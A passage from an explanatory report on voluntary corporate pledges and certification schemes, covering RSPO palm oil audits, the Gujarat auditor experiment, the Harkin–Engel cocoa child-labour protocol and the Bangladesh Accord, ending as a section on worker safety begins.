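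About 20% of the world's palm oil, or 16.2 million tonnes a year, is certified, roughly the same share as in 2017. The RSPO's 2026 announcement describes this tonnage as the amount sold in 2025, but RSPO's *ACOP 2025 reporting is approaching* gives the same figure for certified production in members' 2024 reports, so the exact year is unclear. RSPO members grow 39% of the world's palm oil, so almost half of what they grow is uncertified. They also process 76.8% of the palm oil the world consumes, according to RSPO figures. Carlson and colleagues identified 68 member companies with plantations in Indonesia. Of the 59 in their database, only 34 had any certified plantations.

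Because four-fifths of the market is uncertified, companies can easily reshuffle their supply. A company can certify its old estates, sell their oil to customers who ask for certified oil, and sell the oil from newly cleared land to everyone else.

### Deforestation on certified estates

Carlson and colleagues compiled a database of 2,331 Indonesian plantations covering about 188,000 square kilometres. Of these plantations, 163 were certified or had formally begun the process. They used satellite data to track the loss of dense forest on each plantation from 2001 to 2015.

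Certified and uncertified plantations differed long before certification began, so the researchers matched each certified plantation with uncertified ones in the same region that had similar characteristics, including deforestation up to 2008. They then measured how clearing changed after certification relative to the matched plantations. Their model also accounted for lasting differences between plantations, such as ownership, and for events, such as droughts, that affected all of them in the same year.

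Certification reduced the rate at which plantations lost their remaining forest from an estimated 9.8% a year to 6.6%, a cut of a third. Through 2015 this saved about 2,100 hectares, a small area compared with the estimated 1.8 million hectares that the soy moratorium saved in its first ten years. The comparison is crude, since the first Indonesian certificate dates only from 2009 and the palm oil estimate covers one country, but timing alone can't explain a difference that large.

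The effect was strong in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, but statistically undetectable in Sumatra, where certified plantations had even less forest. It disappeared when the researchers also counted areas with thinner tree cover as forest. They found no effect on the clearing of forested peatland, although they had few plantations for that test. Certified plantations had fewer fires, but the difference began years before certification, so certification probably did not cause it.

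The total was small mainly because the certified estates had little forest left to lose. In 2000, forest covered 12% of their area, compared with 36% on uncertified plantations. By 2015, the certified estates held less than 1% of the forest remaining inside Indonesian oil palm plantations.

This is partly because certified plantations tended to be older. The average one dated from 1993, before the RSPO existed. Companies usually certified their oldest estates first, and they could apply only once they had a working mill and had cleared and planted enough land to supply it. This age bias should shrink as members certify the rest of their land.

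Other causes may last longer. Certifying recently cleared land can mean paying compensation and extra audit costs, which discourages companies with a lot of forest from joining. Indonesian rules also require a company to use all the arable land it leases, including forested land, so a company that protects forest may break its lease. Carlson and colleagues suggest that some members respond by avoiding forested land or giving it up. The certified company then has a clean record, but whether the forest survives depends on who gets the land next.

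More troublingly, some companies may have cleared forest early because they expected to join. Certified estates lost 84% of their forest between 2000 and 2015, compared with 38% on uncertified ones, and about 97% of the loss on certified estates came before they began the certification process. When the researchers matched plantations only on their history up to 2003, the year before the RSPO's founding, the estates that later gained certificates had cleared 36% faster than their matches four to eight years before certification. The reduction after certification was then only 20% and not statistically significant. This pattern could have an innocent explanation, since plantations often seek certification when a new mill opens and planting has just finished. The data don't show which explanation is right, but if companies did rush to clear, the prospect of certification caused some of the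 clearing that the 33% figure leaves out.

Leakage may also have cancelled some of the benefit. In its review of earlier research, *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector* reports that clearing shifted to land outside Indonesia's officially designated State Forest, offsetting the reductions from certification.

### Audits that missed violations

The satellite study did not test whether certified growers obeyed the RSPO's rules, which also cover land rights and labour. That job falls to the auditors. In November 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning organisation based in London, and Grassroots, a Malaysian group, published nine case studies of their work under the title *Who Watches the Watchmen?*

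Some auditors overlooked indigenous communities' land claims, the habitat of critically endangered species or the risk that plantations were using trafficked workers. EIA also accused auditors of writing fraudulent reports to disguise violations, and in some cases auditors appeared to have colluded with the growers, according to Mongabay's *Greenwashing RSPO audits rife with mistakes and fraud, report finds* (2015).

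Nine cases picked by campaigners can't show how common bad audits are, but there is some evidence from inside the scheme that the problem is widespread. RSPO's *Resolution GA15 6c*, a text written for the organisation's general assembly, notes that ASI's own reviews found that a great many audits had failed to identify breaches. It attributes this to auditors being "chosen and paid for directly by the companies that they assess".

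The RSPO responded quickly at first. Stefano Savi, its outreach director, told Eco-Business that it had acted on four of the nine cases before the report came out (*RSPO label under fresh scrutiny*). One auditor, TUV NORD Indonesia, had lost its approval. Savi promised the RSPO and ASI would assess every auditor by the end of 2016, and said the complaints panel already took steps to avoid conflicts of interest. Within a week of the report, members passed a resolution to improve the quality and oversight of audits (Eco-Business, *RSPO votes to tighten checks*).

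Carrying it out was harder. The RSPO set up an Assurance Task Force, but EIA's *Who Watches the Watchmen? 2* (2019) called it disorganised and chronically late, and judged that it had failed to meet its objectives. EIA is a determined critic and was judging the RSPO's response to complaints EIA itself had made. But an independent review by Adam Harrison, a former RSPO board member, also raised doubts about the scheme's credibility, according to EIA's *Sustainable palm oil watchdog’s credibility questioned by independent review*.

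Campaigners also fault the RSPO for tolerating poor work after learning of it. Eco-Business' *RSPO accused of letting palm oil firm proceed with dodgy audits* reports that a subsidiary of Goodhope Asia Holdings submitted incomplete and partly inaccurate planning documents for a new plantation in West Papua. Greenpeace, EIA and two other organisations said the RSPO knew the documents fell short of its requirements and still let the company give public notice of the planting.

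### The Gujarat audit trial

None of these cases shows that payment by the client caused the bad audits. Auditors might also miss things because they lack time, training or local knowledge. Separating these explanations would require changing how auditors are hired and paid while keeping everything else the same.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did something close to this in the Indian state of Gujarat, though their trial concerned government-regulated factory pollution, not palm oil. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked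 losing their licence for false reports.

Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Researchers randomly put about half into a reformed system and left the rest as they were. The reformed system assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely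 their readings matched these back-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Back-checks at plants outside the reform showed how unreliable ordinary audits were. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An invented reading in that range would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

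The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the reformed plants. This is strong evidence that incentives were the main problem, because a firm's skill and character should not change from one plant to another.

Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants outside the reform account for part of that gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated gap fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

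Pollution fell without much change in compliance because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over. Honest audits made detection more likely for every plant, but only the dirtiest were likely to face severe penalties if caught.

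The experiment can't show which part of the reform produced the results, because the treated plants got all of it. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues think that some parts would do little alone. For example, an auditor paid from a central fund might still take bribes if nobody repeats the measurements. They also warn that over more than two years the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

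The finding about auditors probably applies to palm oil better than the finding about pollution does. RSPO auditors also depend on the companies they judge, so they have a similar motive to be lenient. But Gujarat's plants could not opt out of the audit system, and their regulator could shut off their electricity, while a grower that dislikes a strict auditor can leave the RSPO. An auditor's judgment that villagers freely agreed to give up their land is also much harder to repeat than a chemical measurement, which a second technician can take again a few days later and get a comparable number.

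### Why growers still pay their auditors

The RSPO general assembly resolution that criticised client-paid auditing cited the Gujarat trial as evidence that random selection and indirect payment make audits more rigorous and independent.

The RSPO later commissioned a study of whether to cut the financial link. Its *Call for proposal initial study on de-linking business relations* asked consultants to find ways of doing so without affecting the business models of those involved, which limited how far any proposal could go. The most promising option was a central fund whose manager would collect the fees, pay the certification bodies and assign them to growers according to the auditor's past performance and the risk at the plantation. This resembles the Gujarat system, but without random assignment.

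Most of the people consulted accepted that the present arrangement risks a conflict of interest, but they were not convinced that ending it would make certification credible. The study could not establish how much malpractice there was. InfoSAWIT (2024) reports that most did not consider separation the best solution. Their doubts are reasonable, because the Gujarat reform included back-checks and a central fund might not. But this is a better reason to add back-checks than to let growers keep choosing their auditors. EIA's *The RSPO’s Rules on Deforestation, Legality and Traceability* (June 2025) still listed the practice among the scheme's unresolved problems.

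### The Indonesian Palm Oil Pledge

Some of the largest companies in the trade also tried a pledge stricter than the RSPO's rules, which at the time allowed some forest clearing and some planting on peat. Wilmar, Golden Agri-Resources, Cargill and Asian Agri signed the Indonesian Palm Oil Pledge with the Indonesian Chamber of Commerce at a United Nations climate summit in September 2014. Musim Mas and Astra Agro Lestari joined later (ConfectioneryNews, *IPOP disbands*, 2016). The signatories promised palm oil free of deforestation and, according to The Nation's *Palm oil companies ditch landmark Indonesian 'zero deforestation' pact*, no development on peat of any depth.

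The government soon opposed the pledge, whose terms went well beyond Indonesian Sustainable Palm Oil (ISPO), the state certification scheme. SIIA's *Post-IPOP how Indonesia can lead in palm oil sustainability* explains that officials saw the pledge as an infringement of sovereignty and thought it might serve American interests. They also feared that small farmers who could not meet the standard would lose their buyers. That was a reasonable worry, because small farmers have less money and expertise to adapt than large estates. The signatories opened a secretariat in Jakarta to talk to the ministries, but it did not win them over.

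Competition law was the opponents' most effective tool against the pledge. In October 2015 KPPU, Indonesia's competition authority, warned in a letter that the pledge might lead to cartel-like behaviour by creating barriers for farmers who sold to its members. Gamal Nasir, the agriculture ministry's director general for plantations, told The Jakarta Post that the government could use the letter as a basis for disbanding the pledge (*Govt looks disband zero deforestation pledge*, 2016). PYMNTS's *Indonesia palm producers being probed* reported that KPPU went further in April 2016 and announced that the agreement "cannot be implemented". KPPU's statement warned of a potential cartel but did not claim that the companies had fixed prices.

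On 1 July 2016, the signatories dissolved the pledge, less than two years after signing it. They said that recent government policies, including a new agency to restore peatland, had fulfilled its purpose. That explanation is hard to take at face value. According to Mongabay's *Under government pressure, palm oil giants disband green pledge* (2016), their representatives had met economic ministers that same week and agreed to work through ISPO instead of their own arrangement. The companies may have welcomed the new policies, but they also faced a cartel investigation and two hostile ministries in the country where they grew or bought their palm oil.

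The former signatories went back to their individual zero-deforestation policies, which carry less antitrust risk because they do not require competitors to agree. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector* finds that companies largely kept such commitments, but that deforestation would have been no higher without them.

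## Cocoa: a pledge on child labour made in place of a law

Governments helped end the soy moratorium and the Indonesian palm oil pledge, but in cocoa two American legislators negotiated the pledge themselves, and in return Congress dropped a plan to label chocolate. Most of the large chocolate companies backed the pledge, the Harkin–Engel Protocol of 2001. They missed its main deadline in 2005 and the looser targets that followed, and by 2019 child labour was more common in West Africa's cocoa areas than it had been a decade earlier.

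### The label and the deal

Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana grow about two-thirds of the world's cocoa, mostly on small family farms. In 2000 and 2001, British and American journalists reported that traffickers were selling children to work on Ivorian farms. Eliot Engel, a congressman from New York, responded with an amendment to give the Food and Drug Administration $250,000 to develop a label for chocolate made without child slavery, like the "dolphin safe" label on tuna. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2001 by 291 votes to 115, and the Senate seemed likely to agree.

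The industry hired two former Senate leaders, George Mitchell and Bob Dole, to lobby against the amendment, and they encouraged the companies to make a deal. A Senate statement in the Congressional Record (2002) sets out the conditions put to the industry. The companies had to commit to a plan with deadlines for ending the worst forms of child labour throughout their supply chain, and then persuade outside groups with expertise in the problem to join as full partners.

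Engel and Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa reached the agreement with the industry in September 2001, before the Senate had voted on the label. Two trade bodies, the Chocolate Manufacturers Association and the World Cocoa Foundation, signed it, and the heads of eight companies, including Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Barry Callebaut, signed as witnesses. The International Cocoa Initiative's *Harkin Engel Protocol* describes it as the first agreement in which an entire industry took responsibility for the worst forms of child labour in its supply chain.

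After publicly acknowledging the problem and setting up an advisory group, the industry was to:

- sign a joint statement with other interested groups by December 2001 on the need to end the worst forms of child labour in cocoa
- agree a memorandum of cooperation by May 2002, providing for research, independent monitoring and public reporting
- set up a joint foundation by July 2002 to run projects in the field
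- develop and carry out industry-wide standards of public certification by July 2005, showing that cocoa had been grown "without any of the worst forms of child labor".

The term "worst forms" comes from a 1999 treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO). It covers slavery, trafficking, forced labour and work likely to harm a child's health or safety. Spraying pesticide at age 12 would count, but helping to dry beans after school at age 15 normally would not.

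The Protocol had no penalty for missing a date. Consumers could boycott the companies, and Congress could take up the labelling proposal again, but both depended on people staying angry for four years. The International Labor Rights Forum (ILRF), a campaigning group, wrote in its review that the Protocol was meant to assure consumers that chocolate companies were acting ethically. The Protocol could reassure consumers from the day it was announced, long before anybody had certified any cocoa.

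### How certification became a regional target

The industry broadly met the early deadlines, which required signatures and a new organisation. But in July 2005 it had no certification system. The trade associations admitted they had hoped to be further along, and agreed with Harkin and Engel to have a system covering half of the two countries' cocoa-growing areas by July 2008.

The companies had also changed what they meant by certification. Under their version, researchers would survey a sample of farming households, publish how many children were doing dangerous work, and report on efforts to help them, and an outside body would verify the process. A district where many children worked with machetes could pass if they had been counted properly and a programme to help them was under way. A shopper would probably take certification to mean that someone had checked the farms that supplied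 the chocolate.

The industry had a practical reason for this. More than a million small farms grow cocoa in the two countries, and traders mix their beans long before export, so few companies in 2005 could say which farms had supplied them. Even so, the industry was now offering a statement about the region instead of the one it had promised about the cocoa.

In 2008 the parties again postponed the deadline for a verified system covering the whole sector in both countries, this time to the end of 2010. In September 2010 the industry, the US Department of Labor and the two West African governments signed a Framework of Action. It aimed to reduce the worst forms of child labour in the two countries' cocoa sectors by 70% by 2020. The Labor Department committed $10 million and the industry $7 million.

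The 70% target had one advantage over certification, since a survey could show whether it had been met. But it applied to two countries as a whole and gave no company a share of the reduction to deliver, so a company that did nothing could not be in breach. The industry had originally promised to remove the worst forms of child labour from its supply chain. It now promised to work with governments to help remove most of them from a region, by a date 15 years after the first deadline.

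On the Protocol's tenth anniversary, three campaign groups complained that the companies had made the pledge "in lieu of legislation" and that hundreds of thousands of children were still in the worst forms of child labour (FoodBev, 2011).

### The monitors and who paid them

The Protocol called for a foundation, which was set up in Geneva in 2002 as the International Cocoa Initiative. Chocolate and cocoa companies provide much of its money and share its board with people from outside the industry. It runs projects in cocoa villages and helps companies design their own, so it is closer to a project partner than to a compliance body.

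After the industry missed the 2005 deadline, the US Labor Department hired Tulane University to independently track how companies and governments were carrying out the Protocol. Tulane surveyed households in the 2008/09 and 2013/14 seasons. Tulane's *Survey Research on Child Labor in West African Cocoa Growing Areas* (2015) estimated that 2.12 million children were in child labour in cocoa in the second season, up from 1.75 million in the first.

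For the 2018/19 survey the department chose NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The cocoa companies could not choose the researchers at Tulane or NORC or withhold their fee, so the researchers were more independent than palm oil's auditors. But their reports had few consequences, because they could state how many children were working in the two countries but not which company was buying the cocoa, and so nobody could use the findings to punish a particular company.

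### The 2018/19 survey

NORC's researchers visited a sample of farming households in the cocoa-growing areas of both countries and asked about the children's work. According to the International Cocoa Initiative's *ICI technical summary of NORC Report*, the survey aimed to measure changes in child labour and hazardous child labour, and to assess the programmes meant to reduce them. Children counted as child labourers if they worked more hours than the limit for their age or did hazardous tasks, such as carrying heavy loads, using sharp tools or handling farm chemicals.

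NORC estimated that 1.56 million children were in child labour in cocoa, nearly all of them doing hazardous work. The share of children in farming households who were in child labour in cocoa rose from 31% in 2008/09 to 45% in 2018/19 (Whoriskey 2020, *U.S. report*). A 70% cut from the 2008/09 rate would have brought it to about 9%.

These figures are a poor measure of slavery and trafficking, the abuses that had alarmed Congress. Most of the children worked on family farms, and a household survey can easily miss a trafficked child whom a farmer has reason to hide.

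The findings were contested before they were published. A draft leaked to Reuters in spring 2020 put the number of children working in the sector at more than 2 million. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Child labour increases over the decade on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast* reports that Fifi Boafo, a spokesman for Ghana's cocoa regulator, rejected both the method and the wording of some questions. The Ivorian and Ghanaian governments also objected to comparisons with the 2013/14 data, which had proved flawed. According to ESM Magazine's *US report on child labour on West Africa cocoa farms faces review*, the Labor Department had a group of independent experts review the report.

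That objection had merit. The drop of a quarter in five years, from Tulane's 2.12 million to NORC's 1.56 million, could come largely from differences in how each team drew its sample and scaled it up to the whole population. The comparison with 2008/09 is safer, but it still depends on adjustments to make surveys by two different institutions comparable.

Campaigners suspected that the changes were political. A week before publication, Green America's *NGOs* (2020) asked whether industry and governments were watering down the data, and cited leaked World Cocoa Foundation strategy papers as evidence that the industry cared more about its message than about farmers' poverty. The final total was lower than the draft's, but the report still showed an increase over the decade, which was the more embarrassing result. Errors in the adjustments might change the size of that increase, but they are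 unlikely to be hiding a reduction close to 70%.

### The industry's reply

Richard Scobey, president of the World Cocoa Foundation, accepted that the problem persisted. He argued that the people who set the targets had not understood how complex it was, or foreseen how much more cocoa the region would grow. Production rose by 62% over the decade. The industry proposed a new partnership with governments, UN agencies and farmers' groups to address the causes of child labour, above all poverty (ConfectioneryNews, *World Cocoa Foundation says chocolate companies are committed to tackling causes*, 2020).

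Production growth explains part of the increase in the number of children at work, since growing more cocoa takes more labour. It is a weaker excuse for the companies, because they bought the extra cocoa. Poverty also depends partly on what farmers are paid. *The Cocoa Industry and Child Labour* reports that the world price averaged 78 cents a pound in August 2004, and that farmers received substantially less after everyone along the supply chain had taken a profit.

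A second NORC study, the *Assessment of Effectiveness of Cocoa Industry Interventions in Reducing Child Labor* (2020), gave the industry better evidence. It examined company programmes, such as those in which local monitors visit farms, identify children doing dangerous work and help them get to school. The industry read it as showing that hazardous child labour was about a third lower in communities with such programmes. The World Cocoa Foundation, which had signed the Protocol, paid for the study, though the data it drew on had been collected for the Labor Department. Companies also choose where to run programmes and may favour villages that are easier to reach and already have a school, which could explain some of the difference.

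Even so, the result is plausible, and it suggests that the companies' main failure was running schemes that were too small. ConfectioneryNews' *NORC final report released* (2020) puts the industry's recent spending on voluntary schemes at $215 million, or roughly $140 for each child in NORC's estimate, spread over several years.

### The record since 2020

The 2018/19 survey appears to be the latest comparable measurement across both countries. The Labor Department also commissioned the American Institutes for Research's *Progress Indicator Report*, which proposes ways to track changes in child labour and forced labour in cocoa. But in March 2025 the department cancelled its grants for fighting child labour abroad, so the government that paid for the independent surveys has largely withdrawn from this work.

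The courts have not filled the gap. Six Malians who said they had been trafficked as children to Ivorian cocoa farms sued Nestlé's American subsidiary and Cargill. In June 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that general business decisions made in the United States were not enough for the statute they had sued under to cover abuses in Africa.

Binding rules are now more likely to come from Europe. From December 2027 the European Union will ban the sale of goods made with forced labour, including forced child labour. A separate directive adopted in 2024 requires large companies to look for and address human rights abuses among their suppliers. Governments have since agreed to limit it to the largest firms and delay it until 2029.

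### Did the pledge prevent a law?

The events of 2001 are about as clear a case as any of companies offering a pledge to avoid a law. It is harder to tell from history whether pledges generally prevent laws, because we can't know how legislators would have voted without the pledge.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the idea with experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants considered environmental problems that government might regulate. The researchers varied only what companies were doing voluntarily about those problems, so they could attribute differences in support for regulation to the voluntary programmes.

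Fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. This is perhaps more surprising for activists and officials, who follow these issues closely and might have been expected to recognise a weak offer. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so high coverage makes a pledge better at deterring a law, whether or not the signatories keep it. The cocoa industry came close to full participation, with its main trade bodies and largest companies behind the Protocol.

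The experiments concerned the environment rather than child labour, and recorded what people said soon after learning of a programme. They can't show how long the effect lasts, or whether support for a law recovers once companies miss a deadline. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that researchers had rarely asked whether private schemes change what voters want, so the evidence is still limited.

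A pledge that displaces a law can sometimes be worthwhile. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) uses a formal model to show that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Activists benefit when no regulator is likely to act and companies regulate themselves to avoid or end a boycott. If a regulator is ready to act, companies regulate themselves to forestall regulation, and the companies benefit. In this model, who benefited from the 2001 pledge depends on whether Congress was ready to act.

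There are good reasons to doubt that the Protocol displaced an effective law. The House had only voted for money to develop a label, and the Senate had not voted at all. American inspectors had no authority on African farms. To award the label honestly, someone would have had to trace beans to individual farms and check those farms, which the industry failed to do by 2005. The United States already banned imports made with forced labour, but until Congress changed the law in 2016, the ban exempted goods that the country could not produce in sufficient quantity, and it grows almost no cocoa. On this view, the Protocol replaced a measure that would have had little effect, and it at least brought money, projects and regular surveys.

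This argument is persuasive about 2001 but less persuasive about later years. A label would not have required every farm to pass. If only a few companies could trace their cocoa, only they could have used the label, and the others would have had a commercial reason to catch up. Congress could also have strengthened a weak law later, or required companies to report on their suppliers. Instead, in 2005, 2008 and 2010, the legislators best placed to revive the threat of a law agreed to a new deadline. The companies could also have made their promises binding without Congress by signing enforceable contracts, as clothing brands did in Bangladesh in 2013.

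## Garment factories: the Bangladesh Accord and its rival

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of clothing factories near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Within a month, unions and a group of mostly European brands had signed a contract, the Bangladesh Accord, under which the unions could take a brand to arbitration for breaking its promises. Several large American retailers refused to sign and formed a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Both schemes reported that factories had fixed about nine in ten of the hazards found. The contract's legal force mainly affected the brands, two of which settled claims by the unions.

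### Audits before the collapse

Rana Plaza had a permit for commercial use, but its owner had illegally converted it to fit in more factories, according to *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020). Cracks appeared in the walls the day before the building collapsed, but managers told the workers to come in anyway. Government inspection was weak. Inspectors announced their visits in advance and had up to three years to return after finding violations.

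Many Western brands ran their own inspection programmes or hired auditing firms. One firm, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, had audited a factory in Rana Plaza the year before. It later said that checking the building's structure was not part of a social audit, which covers matters such as working hours, child labour and fire precautions. Palm oil's auditors had a financial reason to overlook violations, but even an honest auditor could have passed a factory in Rana Plaza, because nobody had asked for an engineer's opinion of the building.

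Unions and campaigners had been trying since 2011 to get brands to sign a binding safety agreement. Gap took part in the talks but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own programme instead. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups, objected that such programmes were secretive, gave unions no role and did not commit brands to paying suppliers enough to operate safely. Most brands changed their minds only after the collapse.

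### What the brands signed

The first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed. Factory owners were not parties to the contract, although they would have to make the repairs.

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) ran for five years. Each brand had to put the factories making at least 30% of its Bangladeshi output through inspections, repairs and safety training. Its other major suppliers needed inspections and repairs but not training. Together, the two groups had to account for at least 65% of the brand's Bangladeshi output. The remaining factories received a limited first inspection, and any found to be high risk had to make repairs too.

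A steering committee ran the programme. Brands and unions had three seats each, and the ILO provided a neutral chair. The committee appointed a chief inspector, who could not work for a brand, union or factory at the same time. The committee could not interfere with the inspection schedule or the publication of reports unless the inspector was clearly incompetent or dishonest. Brands could ask the inspector to count their own audits towards the programme, but every factory still needed at least one independent inspection.

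Inspectors had two weeks to send their report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands, and up to six more weeks to publish it with any repair plan. The programme also published a list of all the factories that supplied signatories, but kept secret which brands bought from each factory.

Brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. As in Gujarat's reformed audit system, factories neither chose nor paid their inspectors. The brands had some influence through their funding and their half of the steering committee's ordinary seats.

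Under Article 12, brands had to require their suppliers to make repairs by fixed deadlines. Article 22 required brands to negotiate terms that made the repairs "financially feasible" for the factory. Brands could pay for the repairs directly, but they didn't have to. They could instead offer better prices, loans or joint investments, or use help from donors. If a factory still refused to take part, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

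A brand could have avoided these obligations by moving its orders to another country, so signatories promised to keep their orders from major suppliers at roughly the same level or higher for two years, as long as the business remained commercially viable. Brands also had to make suppliers keep paying workers for up to six months if repairs closed a factory. Suppliers had to let workers refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe, a right that might have saved many lives at Rana Plaza.

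Under Article 5 of the Accord, the steering committee had 21 days to decide a dispute by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and the winner could enforce the award in the courts of the losing party's home country. The chocolate companies' pledge, by contrast, gave nobody a right to sue when the companies missed their deadlines.

### The Alliance's alternative

The 29 companies in the Alliance included Walmart, Gap and Target, and accounted for most of North America's garment imports from Bangladesh. The American retailers that turned down the Bangladesh Accord objected to union involvement and binding arbitration, according to Boudreau in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. Some also feared that signing would expose them to lawsuits at home.

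A brand and a union could interpret a phrase such as "financially feasible" very differently, and a company might reasonably hesitate to let an arbitrator decide how much it should pay its suppliers. But the unions had little faith in a promise that a brand could interpret for itself, since voluntary programmes had been in place for years when Rana Plaza collapsed.

Alliance members signed a five-year agreement with one another, but Bossavie and colleagues describe its binding commitments as more limited, including those on paying for repairs. The Alliance was at least as strict with factories as the Accord. It required every supplier to accept inspections, make repairs and train workers, and a factory that failed to comply lost all 29 customers at once. Boudreau reports that it suspended 179 factories, in a programme that covered between 600 and 700. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* likewise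 finds that members of both schemes agreed to stop all business with manufacturers that refused to comply. The schemes differed mainly in what could happen to a brand that neglected its own duties.

The Alliance went further than the Accord in one respect, setting up a helpline in 2014 that workers could call anonymously about wages and working hours as well as safety. The helpline, Amader Kotha ("Our Voice"), outlived the Alliance and had received almost 520,000 calls by January 2026, according to FashionUnited's *How useful are grievance mechanisms for garment workers?*.

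### Coverage and repair rates

By 2016 the Bangladesh Accord covered more than 1,600 factories with over 2 million workers. The Alliance's factories had 1.21 million workers. Boudreau puts the two schemes' combined coverage at 60 to 70% of the sector. The rest was left to the Bangladeshi government, with help from the ILO. According to Just Style, the government's programme inspected 1,549 factories, of which 793 were still active by the time of a 2020–21 official report.

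Subcontracting made the real gap wider. Large factories often pass work to small ones to meet a deadline or cut costs. Bossavie and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of Bangladesh's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered, indirect suppliers, where conditions are generally thought to be worse. The Bangladesh Accord required brands to list their subcontractors, but brands could list only the ones they knew about.

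Inspectors for the Bangladesh Accord had found more than 122,000 safety violations by October 2018, and factories had fixed around 90% of them, according to FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*. The Alliance reported a rate of 93% in its final report, with 428 factories having finished all their repairs, according to New Age's *Alliance announces end of its tenure* (2018).

The Alliance's slightly higher repair rate does not show that it did better than the Accord. Each scheme counted violations on its own list, and a missing exit sign can count as much as an overloaded column in a percentage of violations. Suspending a factory can also raise the repair rate without making anyone safer, if its unfinished repairs then drop out of the total. Critics quoted in International Business Times' *Bangladesh Garment Factories* complained that one of the Alliance's reports lacked transparency and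 specifics.

Still, both rates are high. Both schemes threatened factories with the loss of their main customers, which was probably enough to get most repairs done whether or not the brands had signed a binding contract.

### Two brands in arbitration

The unions could take the brands themselves to arbitration, and in 2016 they brought cases against two. They accused each brand of violating Article 12 by failing to make its suppliers finish repairs on time, and Article 22 by failing to negotiate terms that let the suppliers afford the work. Both brands denied the accusations.

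The unions first took the charges to the steering committee. In each case, one brand representative and one union representative investigated and agreed on some of the facts. For example, they found that one brand had no systematic way of managing repairs until early 2016, almost three years after the contract began. But the committee's three union members found that the charge against that brand had merit, and its three brand members found that it did not.

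The unions then began arbitrations on 8 July and 11 October 2016. They asked the tribunal to declare that the brands had broken the contract and to order the brands to put money for repairs in escrow and give workers hazard pay.

The brands argued that the cases could not go ahead because Article 5 allowed an appeal against a decision of the steering committee, and a tied committee had not made a decision. If the tribunal had accepted this, the brand members could have blocked any case by voting together, unless the chair sided with the unions. The tribunal rejected the argument in September 2017. It noted in *Procedural Order No. 2* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2017) that Article 5 did not say what form a decision must take and that the 21-day limit left little time for a detailed ruling. It found it sufficient that the committee had investigated, discussed the charges and put its conclusion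 in writing.

The tribunal also kept the brands' names secret. It recognised a public interest in the cases, but the contract protected information linking brands to factories. The secrecy weakened the sanction, because shoppers and investors could not tell which companies to punish.

Neither case reached the hearing planned for March 2018. The first brand settled in December 2017 for an undisclosed sum. The second settled the following month, agreeing to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work on pay and conditions, according to IndustriALL. LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the two settlements together covered more than 200 factories. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that both brands had met their obligations by June 2018,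 and the tribunal closed the cases on 17 July.

The $2 million comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, which would not pay for much building work. The cases ended two years after the first filing, by which time the original five-year contract had expired. Because the brands settled, the tribunal never ruled on how much a brand must do to make repairs affordable. But the unions got two multinational companies to pay for safety work in factories the companies did not own, which the unions could hardly have done without a contract. The 2018 successor agreement named the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague as the place for future cases, which removed one source of argument.

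### Effects on workers

The best evidence on whether the schemes made workers safer comes from an experiment with the Alliance's safety committees, since repair counts do not measure that.

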